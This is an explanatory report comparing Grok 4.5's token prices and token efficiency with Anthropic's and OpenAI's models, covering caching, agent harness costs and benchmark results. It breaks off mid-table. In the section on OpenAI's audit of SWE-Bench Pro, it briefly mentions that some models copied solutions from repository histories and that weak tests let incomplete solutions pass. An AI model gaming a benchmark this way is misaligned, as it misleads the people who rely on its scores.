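# Grok 4.5: token use and prices compared with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

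## What is Grok 4.5, and how is the use of an AI model billed?

Grok 4.5 is a large language model, a program that takes in text or images and generates text. SpaceXAI, formerly Elon Musk's artificial intelligence start-up xAI, released it on 8 July 2026. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and in May Musk said that xAI would cease to exist separately and become SpaceXAI, according to Singh's Reuters report, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks*. SpaceXAI promotes the model largely on price. It charges developers $2 for every million tokens (small units of text) that they send to Grok 4.5 and $6 for every million that the model generates. These rates were well below those for Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest models in the week of the release. SpaceXAI also claims that Grok 4.5 needs about half as many tokens as comparable models to do the same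 work. Whether a finished task is cheaper also depends on many factors that a price list doesn't include.

SpaceXAI trained the model jointly with Cursor, whose software helps programmers write code with AI. In June, SpaceX had agreed to buy Anysphere, the start-up behind Cursor, for $60 billion in stock; Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026) lists the third quarter as the closing date. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor's records of how developers and AI tools work on code. The two companies then used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, on problems that leading models failed to solve. They intended the model for long computer tasks, mainly in software engineering but also in data science, finance and legal work.

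Musk called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost". Opus had until recently been Anthropic's top family of models, according to Axios' *Scoop*, so he was comparing Grok 4.5 with the tier just below the best. The scores in SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) support this. Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5, beat Grok 4.5 on four of five coding tests, by 80.4% to 64.7% on SWE-Bench Pro but by only a point on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. Grok 4.5 came first on SWE Marathon, with 29% against 24% for Fable 5. Against Claude Opus 4.8, it won three tests and lost two. SpaceXAI chose the tests and took its rivals' figures from their own publications or from public leaderboards, so the scores show only roughly where Grok 4.5 ranks.

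The comparison covers six rival models. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 and, from June 2026, Claude Fable 5, which it described as more capable than any model it had previously made generally available. OpenAI had GPT-5.5, released on 23 April according to Blockport's *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5.5; API Token Prices Double*, and the three models of the GPT-5.6 family. Sol is the flagship, Terra is a cheaper model that OpenAI rates as competitive with GPT-5.5, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. A small group of partners had access from 26 June, when OpenAI published *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). OpenAI made the family generally available on 9 July, one day after Grok 4.5 was released, so SpaceXAI's charts don't include it. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published with the general release, reports that Sol scored 72.7% on version 1.1 of DeepSWE, a test of long engineering jobs on which SpaceXAI had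 reported 53% for Grok 4.5. The two models were level on SWE-Bench Pro.

All three companies have since released newer models. SpaceXAI now offers Grok 4.6 and 4.7, Anthropic has replaced Claude Fable 5 with Fable 5.2 as its top model, and OpenAI recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning work. They still bill in much the same way.

### What the customer pays for

A token is usually a word or part of a word. Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens and replaces each with a number from the model's fixed vocabulary. The model generates its answer one token at a time, and software turns the numbers back into text. Vocabularies differ, so the same page can contain more tokens for one company's model than for another's.

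A sample request on SpaceXAI's launch page illustrates the difference between input and output tokens. It is an instruction to find, fix and explain a bug, followed by one line of JavaScript that should compute a median. The instruction and the code are billed as input tokens, and the corrected function and the explanation as output tokens, which cost more (three times as much on Grok 4.5).

Before they answer, current models generate reasoning tokens, which the customer usually doesn't see. For the median function, these might cover the fact that JavaScript sorts numbers as if they were words, placing 10 before 9, and that a list of odd length has no element at exactly half its length. Providers bill reasoning tokens as output. SpaceXAI's documentation, in the copy at Tech Dev Notes (2026), lists them at the full output price, and OpenAI has the same rule. In its guide to reasoning models,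 OpenAI says one response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. It also warns that a customer who sets a low limit on output may pay for the reasoning and get no answer, because the model reached the limit first.

Customers can influence how many tokens a model uses by setting its reasoning effort, which controls how long it reasons. Someone who wants the median function fixed quickly might choose "low", and someone hunting a bug that spans twenty files might choose "high". The levels and defaults differ between companies. Grok 4.5 has low, medium and high, with high as the default, and customers cannot switch its reasoning off, according to SpaceXAI's *Model Capabilities*. GPT-5.5 defaults to medium. Opus 4.8 defaults to high and has two higher levels, "extra" and "max", at which it uses more tokens to get better results. A token count therefore means little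 unless the effort setting is also given.

The remaining item is cached input. When a customer sends a text whose beginning the provider has just processed for an earlier request, the provider can reuse that work and charge less for it. SpaceXAI's *Prompt Caching* shows a sample usage record with 125 input tokens, of which 98 came from the cache and 27 were fresh. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5*, the model's price page, lists cached input at $0.30 per million tokens and fresh input at $2. The discount applies only to an unbroken stretch from the start of the text, so if a word near the top changes, everything after it is billed as fresh input.

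Put together, the bill for a request is:

**cost = fresh input × its rate + cached input × its rate + output × its rate + tool fees**

Providers charge tool fees for services they run for the model, such as web searches, but not for commands that run on the customer's own machine. Some providers also charge for writing text to the cache. OpenAI, for example, bills cache writes on GPT-5.6 at 1.25 times the normal input rate.

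A question on OpenAI's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, gives the example of a small request with 500 tokens of fresh input, 2,000 of cached input, 3,000 of reasoning and 300 of visible answer. At Grok 4.5's rates, without tool fees, the cost of this request is as follows.

| Part of the request | Tokens | Rate per million | Cost |
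|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 500 | $2.00 | $0.0010 |
| Cached input | 2,000 | $0.30 | $0.0006 |
| Output: reasoning | 3,000 | $6.00 | $0.0180 |
| Output: visible answer | 300 | $6.00 | $0.0018 |
| Total | 5,800 | | $0.0214 |

The customer pays a little over two cents, 84% of it for reasoning. The price of a request like this one depends almost entirely on the output rate and the length of the reasoning. The proportions are quite different in the kind of work SpaceXAI built Grok 4.5 for.

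### Why agents consume mostly input

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools and receiving their results. The harness is the software that runs the tools and passes text to and from the model. SpaceXAI's harness is Grok Build, Anthropic's is Claude Code, and OpenAI's is Codex. Cursor also offers one.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's harness works. A user asks for, say, an architecture diagram in a project's documentation. The harness sends the model this request with standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model generates a tool call, such as a command to print the existing file. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the text it sent before, and sends the whole text again. This continues until the model generates a closing message to the user instead of another tool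 call. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) mentions inspecting source code, reading incident reports, editing a file and running tests as steps within a single job, and its example task takes 30 model requests.

The harness resends everything because each request to the model stands alone. In the Codex design the provider keeps no running conversation for the model to consult, so whatever the model should take into account at step 30 has to be in the text of request 30. Some simple arithmetic shows how quickly this adds up. If the opening text has P tokens and every step adds a tokens to the history, then n requests send

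**total input = n × P + a × n(n − 1) / 2**

As an example with hypothetical round numbers, suppose that P is 10,000, the agent makes 30 requests, and each step adds 2,000 tokens (500 generated by the model and 1,500 returned by tools). The last request contains 68,000 input tokens. Over the whole task, the harness sends 1,170,000 input tokens and the model generates 15,000 output tokens, so nearly 99% of the tokens are input.

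Without a cache, this task would cost $2.43 on Grok 4.5, all but nine cents of it for input. Nearly all of the input is repetition, and only 68,000 tokens are new when the harness sends them. If the provider finds all the rest in its cache, the bill falls to about 56 cents: 14 for fresh input, 33 for cached input and 9 for output. Bolin notes that with caching, the provider's computation grows in proportion to the length of the conversation rather than to its square. Caching reduces the customer's bill less, because the provider charges the reduced rate for every old token each time the harness resends it. The harness also resends the model's output, so the customer pays for it once at the output rate and then at an input rate in every later request.

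The harness affects cost, whichever model it runs. An early version of one Codex feature listed its tools in an inconsistent order across requests, which caused cache misses. Switching models mid-conversation does the same. The harness may also affect how well a model performs. On version 1.0 of DeepSWE, where each model ran in its own maker's harness, SpaceXAI's charts show Grok 4.5 ahead of Opus 4.8 by 62% to 56%. On version 1.1, where both ran in the same independent harness, Opus 4.8 leads by 59% to 53%. The test also changed between versions, so the harness can't be assumed to explain the whole reversal, but a score or token count still reflects both the model and the harness.

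### Three quantities to keep apart

"Cheaper" can mean a lower price per token, fewer tokens per task, or a lower cost per solved task, and people discussing Grok 4.5 often conflate the three.

Companies advertise a list price per token, which is the published rate before discounts or surcharges. Dividing a whole bill by the total number of tokens, whatever their type, gives an effective price per token. The small request above has an effective price of $3.69 per million tokens, and the 30-step task, with caching, has one of $0.47. The list prices are the same in both cases, but the effective prices differ almost eightfold because the proportions of each token type differ.

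The number of tokens a task takes depends on how the model works. A model that needs few tokens for a given job has high token efficiency, though some sources count only output tokens and others count all tokens. The number of steps has a large effect in agent work. If the agent in the example had finished in 15 requests instead of 30, the harness would have sent 360,000 input tokens, less than a third of the original amount. A model with a lower list price can still cost more per task. At half the price per token but three times as many tokens, in the same mix of token types, the task costs 50% more.

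Rates and token counts together determine the cost per task, which is the average bill for one attempt at a benchmark task, whether or not it succeeds. The cost per solved task is the expected bill for one success, including failed attempts. If an agent costs 56 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time, each solved task costs about $1.12, assuming someone can recognize failures and retry them. An agent that costs 90 cents per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time would cost $1.00 per solved task.

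## What did Grok 4.5 cost at launch, and what did Anthropic and OpenAI charge?

In the week of its release, Grok 4.5 cost 60% less per input token than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 76% less per output token. Press reports mostly compared these two rates, and *SpaceXAI's newest AI model Grok 4.5 dramatically undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI* (Wheatley, 2026) is typical in tone. But most of the input agents use is cached, and at launch a cached token cost the same on Grok 4.5 as on Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The saving against Opus 4.8 on a fairly typical agent job was therefore about 37%. Within ten days, SpaceXAI cut its cached rate, which raised the saving to 56%.

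### SpaceXAI's rates for Grok 4.5

The table combines the rates in SpaceXAI's *Pricing*, as of October 2026, with the cached rates at launch and the rates for a faster version that Cursor sells. All rates are in dollars per million tokens.

| | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, at launch on 8 July | $2.00 | $0.50 | $6.00 |
| Standard, by 18 July | $2.00 | $0.30 | $6.00 |
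| Prompts of 200,000 tokens or more, at launch | $4.00 | $1.00 | $12.00 |
| Prompts of 200,000 tokens or more, after the cut | $4.00 | $0.60 | $12.00 |
| Priority processing, after the cut | $4.00 | $0.60 | $12.00 |
| Fast variant in Cursor | $4.00 | $1.00 | $18.00 |

SpaceXAI seems to have cut the cached rate from $0.50 to $0.30 without announcing it. The launch rate of $0.50 comes from LLM Reference's *Grok 4.5 on xAI Console* (2026), an entry in a third-party price database that was current on 8 July. Forkast's *SpaceXAI ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6 without a model card* gives the same figure. By 18 July, SpaceXAI's own page for the model listed $0.30. SpaceXAI's *Release Notes*, which run to 17 July, list the launch rates for input and output but don't mention a change.

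The evidence only places the cut between 8 and 18 July. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs release notes* (2026), a log of changes to SpaceXAI's documentation, lists price tables with only input and output rates for Grok 4.5 on 13 July, and the addition of cached rates the next day. SpaceXAI may have made the cut when it added those rates, but the log doesn't give the new figures.

Grok 4.5 can take in up to 500,000 tokens at once, but when a prompt (everything the customer sends in one request, cached or not) reaches 200,000 tokens, SpaceXAI doubles the rate. The higher rate applies to every token in the request, including the output, not just those above the threshold. A marketplace listing on AWS gives the same rule. A prompt of 199,999 uncached tokens costs $0.40, while one of 200,000 costs $0.80.

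An agent is more likely to cross the threshold late in a long job. The 30-step agent described earlier starts with a 10,000-token prompt, which grows by 2,000 tokens at each step. If it kept working, with caching at the reduced rate, request 95 would have a prompt of 198,000 tokens and cost 6.6 cents. Request 96 would reach 200,000 tokens and cost 13.3 cents, and later requests would cost slightly more each time. A harness can avoid the jump by shortening the conversation first, but the shortened version may lack a detail the agent needs. SpaceXAI has offered a service that does this shortening, called context compaction, since May 2026.

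Customers can pay for faster service through priority processing, which doubles the rate for every type of token. SpaceXAI applies the cache discount before doubling the rate, and it charges the premium only if its response shows that the request got priority.

SpaceXAI gives no discount on batch requests for Grok 4.5. Many providers charge less for these requests, which they process in the background, typically within 24 hours, and SpaceXAI itself takes 20% off for Grok 4.3 and the Grok 4.20 models. In July it didn't accept batch requests for Grok 4.5 at all, according to a documentation change that Tech Dev Notes recorded on the 14th.

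### Tool and storage fees

In October 2026, SpaceXAI charged these fees for its own tools and storage:

| Service | Fee |
|---|---|
| Web search | $5 per 1,000 calls |
| Running Python code | $5 per 1,000 calls |
| Searching files attached to a message | $5 per 1,000 calls |
| Searching stored collections of documents | $2.50 per 1,000 calls |
| Searching the social network X | $5 per 1,000 posts, $10 per 1,000 user profiles |
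| Storing files | $0.025 per GiB per day |
| Storing collections | $0.10 per GiB per day |
| Downloading files or collections | $0.20 per GiB |

Most of the call fees were probably the same in July, because SpaceXAI had cut the price of its agent tools to at most $5 per 1,000 successful calls in November 2025. The likely exception is the fee for searching X. SpaceXAI now charges for every post a search returns, including quoted posts and posts that others reply to, so a search that returns 50 posts costs 25 cents, compared with at most half a cent under the 2025 limit.

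The text that a tool returns can cost more than the tool call. If a web search returns 5,000 tokens, the customer pays half a cent for the search and one cent for the text as fresh input. Each later request that includes the same text adds 0.15 cents if the text comes from the cache. SpaceXAI charges no call fee for tools that a customer connects from elsewhere, only for the tokens.

SpaceXAI also charges a five-cent penalty for each request that its system blocks before generation for violating the usage guidelines. If the system finds the violation later, the customer pays for the generation as usual. Since April 2026, every response from SpaceXAI's programming interface has included its exact cost.

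### Cursor, Copilot and subscriptions

Cursor sold the model at the same standard rates, $2 for input and $6 for output, and introduced a fast variant at $4 and $18. In August, Cursor listed the fast variant's output rate as $12 on one page of its documentation but still as $18 on another. On both pages, cached input was $0.50 for the standard version and $1 for the fast one, so Cursor hadn't passed on SpaceXAI's price cut.

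All Cursor plans give access to Grok 4.5. Individual and team plans include a usage allowance that Grok 4.5 shares with Composer 2.5, Cursor's own coding model. The two models use up the allowance at different rates because Cursor deducts usage at each model's token prices, according to a reply to Epsilon123's forum thread *Grok 4.5 pricing for subscription plans*. Grok 4.5 costs more per token than standard Composer 2.5 but less than Composer 2.5 Fast, the default in Cursor. Someone using that default could make the allowance last longer by switching to Grok 4.5, provided it used a similar number of tokens.

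According to Cursor's *Models & Pricing*, teams pay a charge per token, on top of the provider's price, for most models from other companies. Cursor counts Grok as one of its own models and exempts it.

In the first weeks, many people paid less than any of these rates. SpaceXAI made Grok 4.5 free for a limited time in Cursor and Grok Build, and Cursor doubled the usage included in its plans through 21 July. Developers in the European Union could not use the model through SpaceXAI's console until 17 July.

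SuperGrok subscribers pay $30 a month and can use Grok Build without paying by the token, according to Amplifying's *Grok Build*. At the standard rates, $30 would buy 15 million tokens of fresh input or 5 million tokens of output. SpaceXAI doesn't publish how much usage the subscription includes, so subscribers can't know in advance whether they will get more or less than that.

GitHub, Microsoft's platform for storing and sharing code, added Grok 4.5 to its Copilot assistant on 28 July. The model is available on paid plans from Copilot Pro upwards, but company administrators have to switch it on first. GitHub said in its announcement that it would bill the model at "provider list pricing". SpaceXAI had already cut its cached rate to $0.30 by then, but GitHub's *How model pricing works* still listed $0.50 in November. GitHub deducts usage from a plan's monthly allowance of credits, which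 are worth one cent each, and charges for further usage at the same rates.

Prices differ at other resellers too. By August OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one interface, had the lower cached rate for Grok 4.5. The code editor Zed adds 10% to Anthropic's prices, so Claude Fable 5 costs $11 for input and $55 for output there. A fair comparison of models therefore uses prices from the same reseller or their developers' own prices.

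### What Anthropic and OpenAI charged in July 2026

The next table gives those prices for the models Grok 4.5 competed with, in dollars per million tokens. It also includes Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's mid-priced model. If a company charges for cache writes, it applies that rate to the stored text instead of the normal input rate.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Cache write | Output | Rule for long prompts |
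|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, at launch | $2.00 | $0.50 | no charge | $6.00 | all rates double from 200,000 tokens |
| Grok 4.5, by 18 July | $2.00 | $0.30 | no charge | $6.00 | same |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $1.00 | $12.50 | $50.00 | no surcharge |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $6.25 | $25.00 | no surcharge |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2.00 | $0.20 | $2.50 | $10.00 | no surcharge |
| GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | no charge | $30.00 | higher rates above 272,000 tokens |
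| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $0.50 | $6.25 | $30.00 | double input and 1.5 times output above 272,000 tokens |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 | $0.25 | $3.125 | $15.00 | same as Sol |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | $0.10 | $1.25 | $6.00 | same as Sol, but above 200,000 tokens |

The Claude rates are from a September 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude Platform*. Reports from July confirm them for the two larger models. Axios reported the same input and output rates for Opus 4.8 on the day Grok 4.5 came out, and Zed reported the same rates for Fable 5 later that month. For Sonnet 5, the September figures are the earliest in this report, and GitHub's November list matches them.

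OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 rates on 26 June, in the preview that Willison (2026) quotes. It described Terra as half the price of GPT-5.5, which fits the $5 and $30 shown for GPT-5.5. The thresholds for long GPT-5.6 prompts come from GitHub's list, and the one for GPT-5.5 comes from Token Plan's *GitHub Copilot*, a less reliable third-party summary. On 30 July, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced price cuts of 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra.

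Opus prices vary by version. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a price list from May, still includes the older Opus 4.1 at $15 for input and $75 for output, three times the rates for the later Opus 4.7. Using the Opus 4.1 price would overstate Grok 4.5's saving on output, at about 92% instead of the 76% against the current model. According to Wheatley, Musk said SpaceXAI's internal assessments found Grok 4.5 "roughly comparable" with Opus 4.7, which cost the same as Opus 4.8, so the saving is the same against either.

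Luna cost half as much as Grok 4.5 for input and the same for output (Quartz, 2026). Sonnet 5 cost the same as Grok 4.5 for input but more for output, at $10. Terra cost 25% more than Grok 4.5 for input and 150% more for output.

The models rank differently on the price of cached input. Anthropic and OpenAI take 90% off their input rate for cached text, whereas SpaceXAI took off 75% at launch and 85% after the cut. At launch, Grok 4.5's smaller discount on a lower input rate brought cached input to $0.50, the same price as on Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Sol. Terra, Sonnet 5 and Luna were cheaper for cached input even after SpaceXAI's cut.

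Cache writes widen Grok 4.5's price advantage. SpaceXAI's price list has no charge for them, so new text costs $2 whether or not a later request reuses it. On Opus 4.8 and Sol, new text that goes into the cache costs $6.25, about 3.1 times Grok 4.5's price, compared with 2.5 times at the standard input rates.

### What one agent job costs at these rates

Applying each model's rates to the same job shows how these differences combine. The job uses 100,000 tokens of new input that go into the cache, 1.8 million tokens of cached input, and 15,000 tokens of output. Every prompt stays below 200,000 tokens.

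These numbers describe an agent that makes about 30 requests. The first prompt contains roughly 27,000 tokens, which might be instructions, tool descriptions and a few files. Each step adds about 2,500 more, so the last prompt contains 100,000. Because the harness resends the conversation each time, the cached total is 18 times as large as the new input. The job is hypothetical and assumes that each model needs the same number of tokens. SpaceXAI disputes that assumption, but keeping token use equal shows the effect of the prices alone.

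| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $1.250 | $1.800 | $0.750 | $3.800 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.625 | $0.900 | $0.450 | $1.975 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.625 | $0.900 | $0.375 | $1.900 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.500 | $0.900 | $0.450 | $1.850 |
| Grok 4.5, at launch | $0.200 | $0.900 | $0.090 | $1.190 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $0.313 | $0.450 | $0.225 | $0.988 |
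| Grok 4.5, by 18 July | $0.200 | $0.540 | $0.090 | $0.830 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $0.250 | $0.360 | $0.150 | $0.760 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.125 | $0.180 | $0.090 | $0.395 |

At launch, the job cost $1.19 on Grok 4.5 and $1.90 on Opus 4.8, or 1.6 times as much. Opus's list prices were 2.5 times as high for input and 4.2 times as high for output, but cached input cost 90 cents on both models, which was three quarters of the Grok 4.5 bill. The 71-cent difference came from new input (about 43 cents) and output (about 28 cents).

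The unannounced cut saved this customer 36 cents, more than free output would have, since the model's output cost nine cents in total. After the cut, Opus 4.8 cost 2.3 times as much as Grok 4.5 for the job, and Sol cost 2.4 times as much. Customers who bought Grok 4.5 through Copilot or at Cursor's listed rates still paid $1.19, or 43% more than SpaceXAI's direct customers.

Terra was cheaper for this job than Grok 4.5 at launch, even though Terra's input and output rates were both higher. Sonnet 5 was cheaper even after the cut, and Luna cost less than half as much. A buyer who compared only input and output rates would have thought Terra and Sonnet 5 were more expensive than Grok 4.5. They might need more tokens or fail more often, which would make their lower cost here misleading.

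Paying for faster processing removes most of the saving. With priority processing, the job costs $1.66 on Grok 4.5 after the cut. With Cursor's fast variant, it costs $2.47, or $2.38 if the lower output rate is correct, either of which is more than Opus 4.8 costs at its normal speed. Anthropic's fast mode is up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price, which would bring the Opus bill to $3.80.

### When the gap is larger or smaller

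The result depends heavily on the mix of tokens. The small request priced earlier, which is mostly reasoning, costs 2.1 cents on Grok 4.5 after the cut, 8.6 cents on Opus 4.8 and 10.3 cents on Sol. For requests like this, the costs differ by about the same ratio as the output rates.

In a longer agent run, the harness resends old text more often, so the cached rate determines more of the total. At launch, this brought the bills for Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.8 closer together with every step. Since the price cut, each cached token has cost 40% less on Grok 4.5 than on Opus 4.8, as long as prompts stay below 200,000 tokens.

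Above that length, Grok 4.5's price advantage disappears. At launch, a request late in a long job, with 245,000 tokens of cached input, 5,000 of new input and 1,000 of output, cost 27.7 cents on Grok 4.5, against 17.9 cents on Opus 4.8 and 18.4 on Sol. The price cut brought Grok 4.5 down to 17.9 cents, the same as Opus. At 300,000 tokens, with the same new input and output, Sol becomes the most expensive at about 40 cents because OpenAI's surcharge applies too, while Grok 4.5 costs about 21 cents and Opus 4.8 about 20. Someone who regularly works with very large codebases would have had little reason to choose Grok 4.5 for its token prices.

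The standard job also assumes that the cache works perfectly. If it failed completely, all 1.9 million input tokens would be fresh, and the job would cost $3.89 on Grok 4.5 and about $9.88 on Opus 4.8, excluding any charges for cache writes. SpaceXSI's *Grok 4.7*, a page on a later model in the same documentation (which now sometimes calls the company SpaceXSI), advises customers to label each conversation with a cache key so that all its requests go to the same server. Without the key, customers often pay the full input price because a request reaches a server that hasn't processed the text before.

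Delays can have the same effect. Anthropic's standard cache write lasts five minutes. If an agent on Opus 4.8 waits longer than that for a slow test or a person's approval, its next request has to write the conversation to the cache again. For an 80,000-token conversation, that costs 50 cents instead of 4 cents. Anthropic also sells a cache write that lasts an hour, at $10 per million tokens on Opus 4.7. At that rate, the standard job would cost about $2.28 instead of $1.90. OpenAI keeps cached text for at least 30 minutes on GPT-5.6, so shorter pauses shouldn't add to the cost.

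For prompts of ordinary length, batch discounts narrow the price gap the most. Anthropic takes 50% off batch work, and OpenAI introduced a half-price batch service in 2024. Summarizing 1,000 documents, with 10,000 tokens of input and 500 of output for each, would cost $23 with Grok 4.5. In a batch, the same work would cost $31.25 with Opus 4.8, down from $62.50, and $12.50 with Sonnet 5. The discount is of little use for agents, because each step depends on the result of the one before. If every step took up to 24 hours, a job of 30 requests could take a month.

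## What does the claim of half as many tokens rest on?

SpaceXAI published no measurements for its general claim that Grok 4.5 needs about half as many tokens as comparable models. The only token counts in its announcement come from one coding test, on which Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting generated 4.2 times as many output tokens as Grok 4.5. At Opus 4.8's default setting, the ratio would probably be between 2 and 2.5. Results from Cursor suggest that OpenAI's models often generate fewer output tokens than Grok 4.5.

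### What SpaceXAI claimed and what the press reported

SpaceXAI made three separate statements about efficiency:

- Grok 4.5 has "roughly 2x the token efficiency of comparable leading models".
- It solves tasks "in under half the number of steps".
- On the coding test SWE-Bench Pro, it generates an average of 15,954 output tokens per task, against 67,020 for Opus 4.8 at max effort.

For the first statement, SpaceXAI doesn't name the test or the rival models, or say whether it counted output tokens or all tokens. The comparison group also differs between parts of the announcement. The passage on prices refers to "comparable" leading models, which would fit Opus 4.8, but the passage on speed refers to the "latest" ones, which would include the stronger Fable 5. SpaceXAI gives no data for the statement about steps either.

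The numbers aren't very consistent. Halving an agent's steps usually saves more than half of its tokens; in the earlier 30-step example, it cut the input by 69%. The ratio of 4.2 on SWE-Bench Pro is also more than double the general claim of 2. SpaceXAI may have averaged several tests and then charted the most favorable one, or counted different kinds of tokens in each case.

Press reports blurred the statements further. Wheatley wrote that Grok 4.5 could match its peers "at about half the cost" because of its token efficiency. Half the tokens would mean half the cost only if the prices were equal, and Grok 4.5's list prices for fresh input and output are lower than Opus 4.8's. If SpaceXAI's claim were true, Grok 4.5 would cost a fifth as much as Opus 4.8 for fresh input and about an eighth as much for output. With half the tokens, the agent job in the previous section would have cost 60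 cents on Grok 4.5 at launch, about a third of the $1.90 on Opus 4.8.

Quartz treated the first two statements as one, reporting that twice the token efficiency meant fewer steps. The Decoder's *Grok 4.5 is so cheap compared to Fable 5 and GPT 5.5* (2026) gave the third as "4.2 times fewer tokens", omitting the words "output" and "max". *Model Drop*, from the newsletter handyai, put the same ratio next to figures of 1.9 million tokens per task for Grok 4.5 and 6.2 million for GPT-5.5. Those figures come from a different test, by the firm Artificial Analysis. They include input tokens, which is the main reason 1.9 million is more than 100 times SpaceXAI's 15,954.

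### The SWE-Bench Pro comparison

SWE-Bench Pro tests whether an agent can add features to existing software. Its tasks come from the history of real code repositories, where developers had already made each change. The agent gets a description of the feature and has to write the code. Hidden tests check that the feature works and that nothing else has broken. The public version has 731 tasks.

SpaceXAI's token counts leave out input tokens, which are most of what an agent uses, and they include no OpenAI model. SpaceXAI doesn't say which harness it used or whether it ran Opus 4.8 itself. The figure of 67,020 may come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, which has a chart of output tokens per task on this test.

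SpaceXAI may also have counted only successful attempts in the Grok 4.5 average. The chart's label refers to tokens per task, but its description says that Grok 4.5 "resolves tasks with" 15,954 tokens. If failed attempts tend to use more tokens, leaving them out would lower the average.

Grok 4.5 also solved fewer of the tasks, 64.7% against 69.2% for Opus 4.8. On the public version that would be about 473 tasks against 506. This difference explains little of the gap in tokens. Dividing each model's output by its success rate gives about 24,700 tokens per solved task for Grok 4.5 and 96,900 for Opus 4.8, still 3.9 times as many.

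The effort setting matters much more. SpaceXAI's token count for Opus 4.8 is for max effort, two levels above the default. Anthropic found that the model reached its best score on SWE-Bench Pro at "extra", the level below max, and did about equally well at max, so the additional tokens did not improve its score. At its lowest setting, Opus 4.8 matched the older Opus 4.7's best score of 64.3%, which is within half a point of Grok 4.5's score. A comparison at equal quality would therefore use Opus 4.8 at low effort.

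In SpaceXAI's defense, Anthropic's published score of 69.2% was also measured at max effort, so pairing it with the token count from a lower setting would have been wrong. Grok 4.5 has no setting above high, so the chart probably compares each model at its own maximum. But a customer who switches from Opus 4.8 at its default setting can't expect to save as many tokens as the chart suggests.

### OpenAI's audit of the test

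In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken.

OpenAI first used an automated filter, which flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. In one review of the suspect tasks, AI agents with access to the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review marked 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the 731. In a separate review, five experienced software engineers looked at each suspect task, and they marked 249 as broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that had passed the filter, so the true number could be higher.

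OpenAI found four main kinds of flaw. Some hidden tests accept only one way of writing the code, so other correct solutions fail. Some task descriptions leave out requirements that the tests enforce, and others point the model toward the wrong behavior. Finally, some tests check too little, so incomplete solutions pass.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to dislike SWE-Bench Pro, since its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.6% on it and Claude Fable 5 scored 80%. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Anthropic still included SWE-Bench Pro scores in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which it released on 24 July.

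The audit doesn't make SpaceXAI's token counts wrong. A count records how much text a model generated, and a faulty hidden test can't change that afterwards. The scores are another matter. Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.8 differ by about 33 tasks, while roughly 220 tasks are broken, so the flaws could be hiding a larger difference in quality or creating one that doesn't exist. This makes it hard to say what the additional tokens bought. (A broken task isn't always an impossible one. The best models pass about 80% of the test, which they couldn't do if 30% of it were unsolvable.)

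Some of the flaws may also favor models that use few tokens. If a test checks too little, a model that stops early can pass with an incomplete solution. A vague description may lead a model at max effort to reason at length about what the task's author wanted. The audit doesn't give token counts for broken and sound tasks, so the size of this effect, if there is one, is unknown.

### Cursor's results at different effort settings

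Cursor publishes results for many models at every effort setting on its own test, CursorBench. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, describes the tasks as ambiguous, multi-file jobs from real Cursor sessions. They include finding bugs, planning changes and reviewing code. The table shows some of the results Cursor published in late July for version 3.2.

| Model and effort | Score | Output tokens per task | Steps per task | Cost per task |
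|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, high | 66.7% | 19,521 | 33 | $1.51 |
| Grok 4.5, low | 63.5% | 15,841 | 31 | $1.22 |
| Claude Fable 5, max | 70.5% | 103,525 | 72 | $17.32 |
| Claude Fable 5, high | 66.5% | 43,747 | 48 | $8.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 62.3% | 71,411 | 44 | $5.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra | 59.4% | 51,121 | 40 | $4.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high | 58.0% | 33,548 | 33 | $3.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low | 53.1% | 19,624 | 27 | $2.02 |
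| GPT-5.5, high | 58.4% | 12,183 | 28 | $2.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 67.2% | 28,320 | 48 | $5.69 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 63.5% | 13,867 | 32 | $2.79 |

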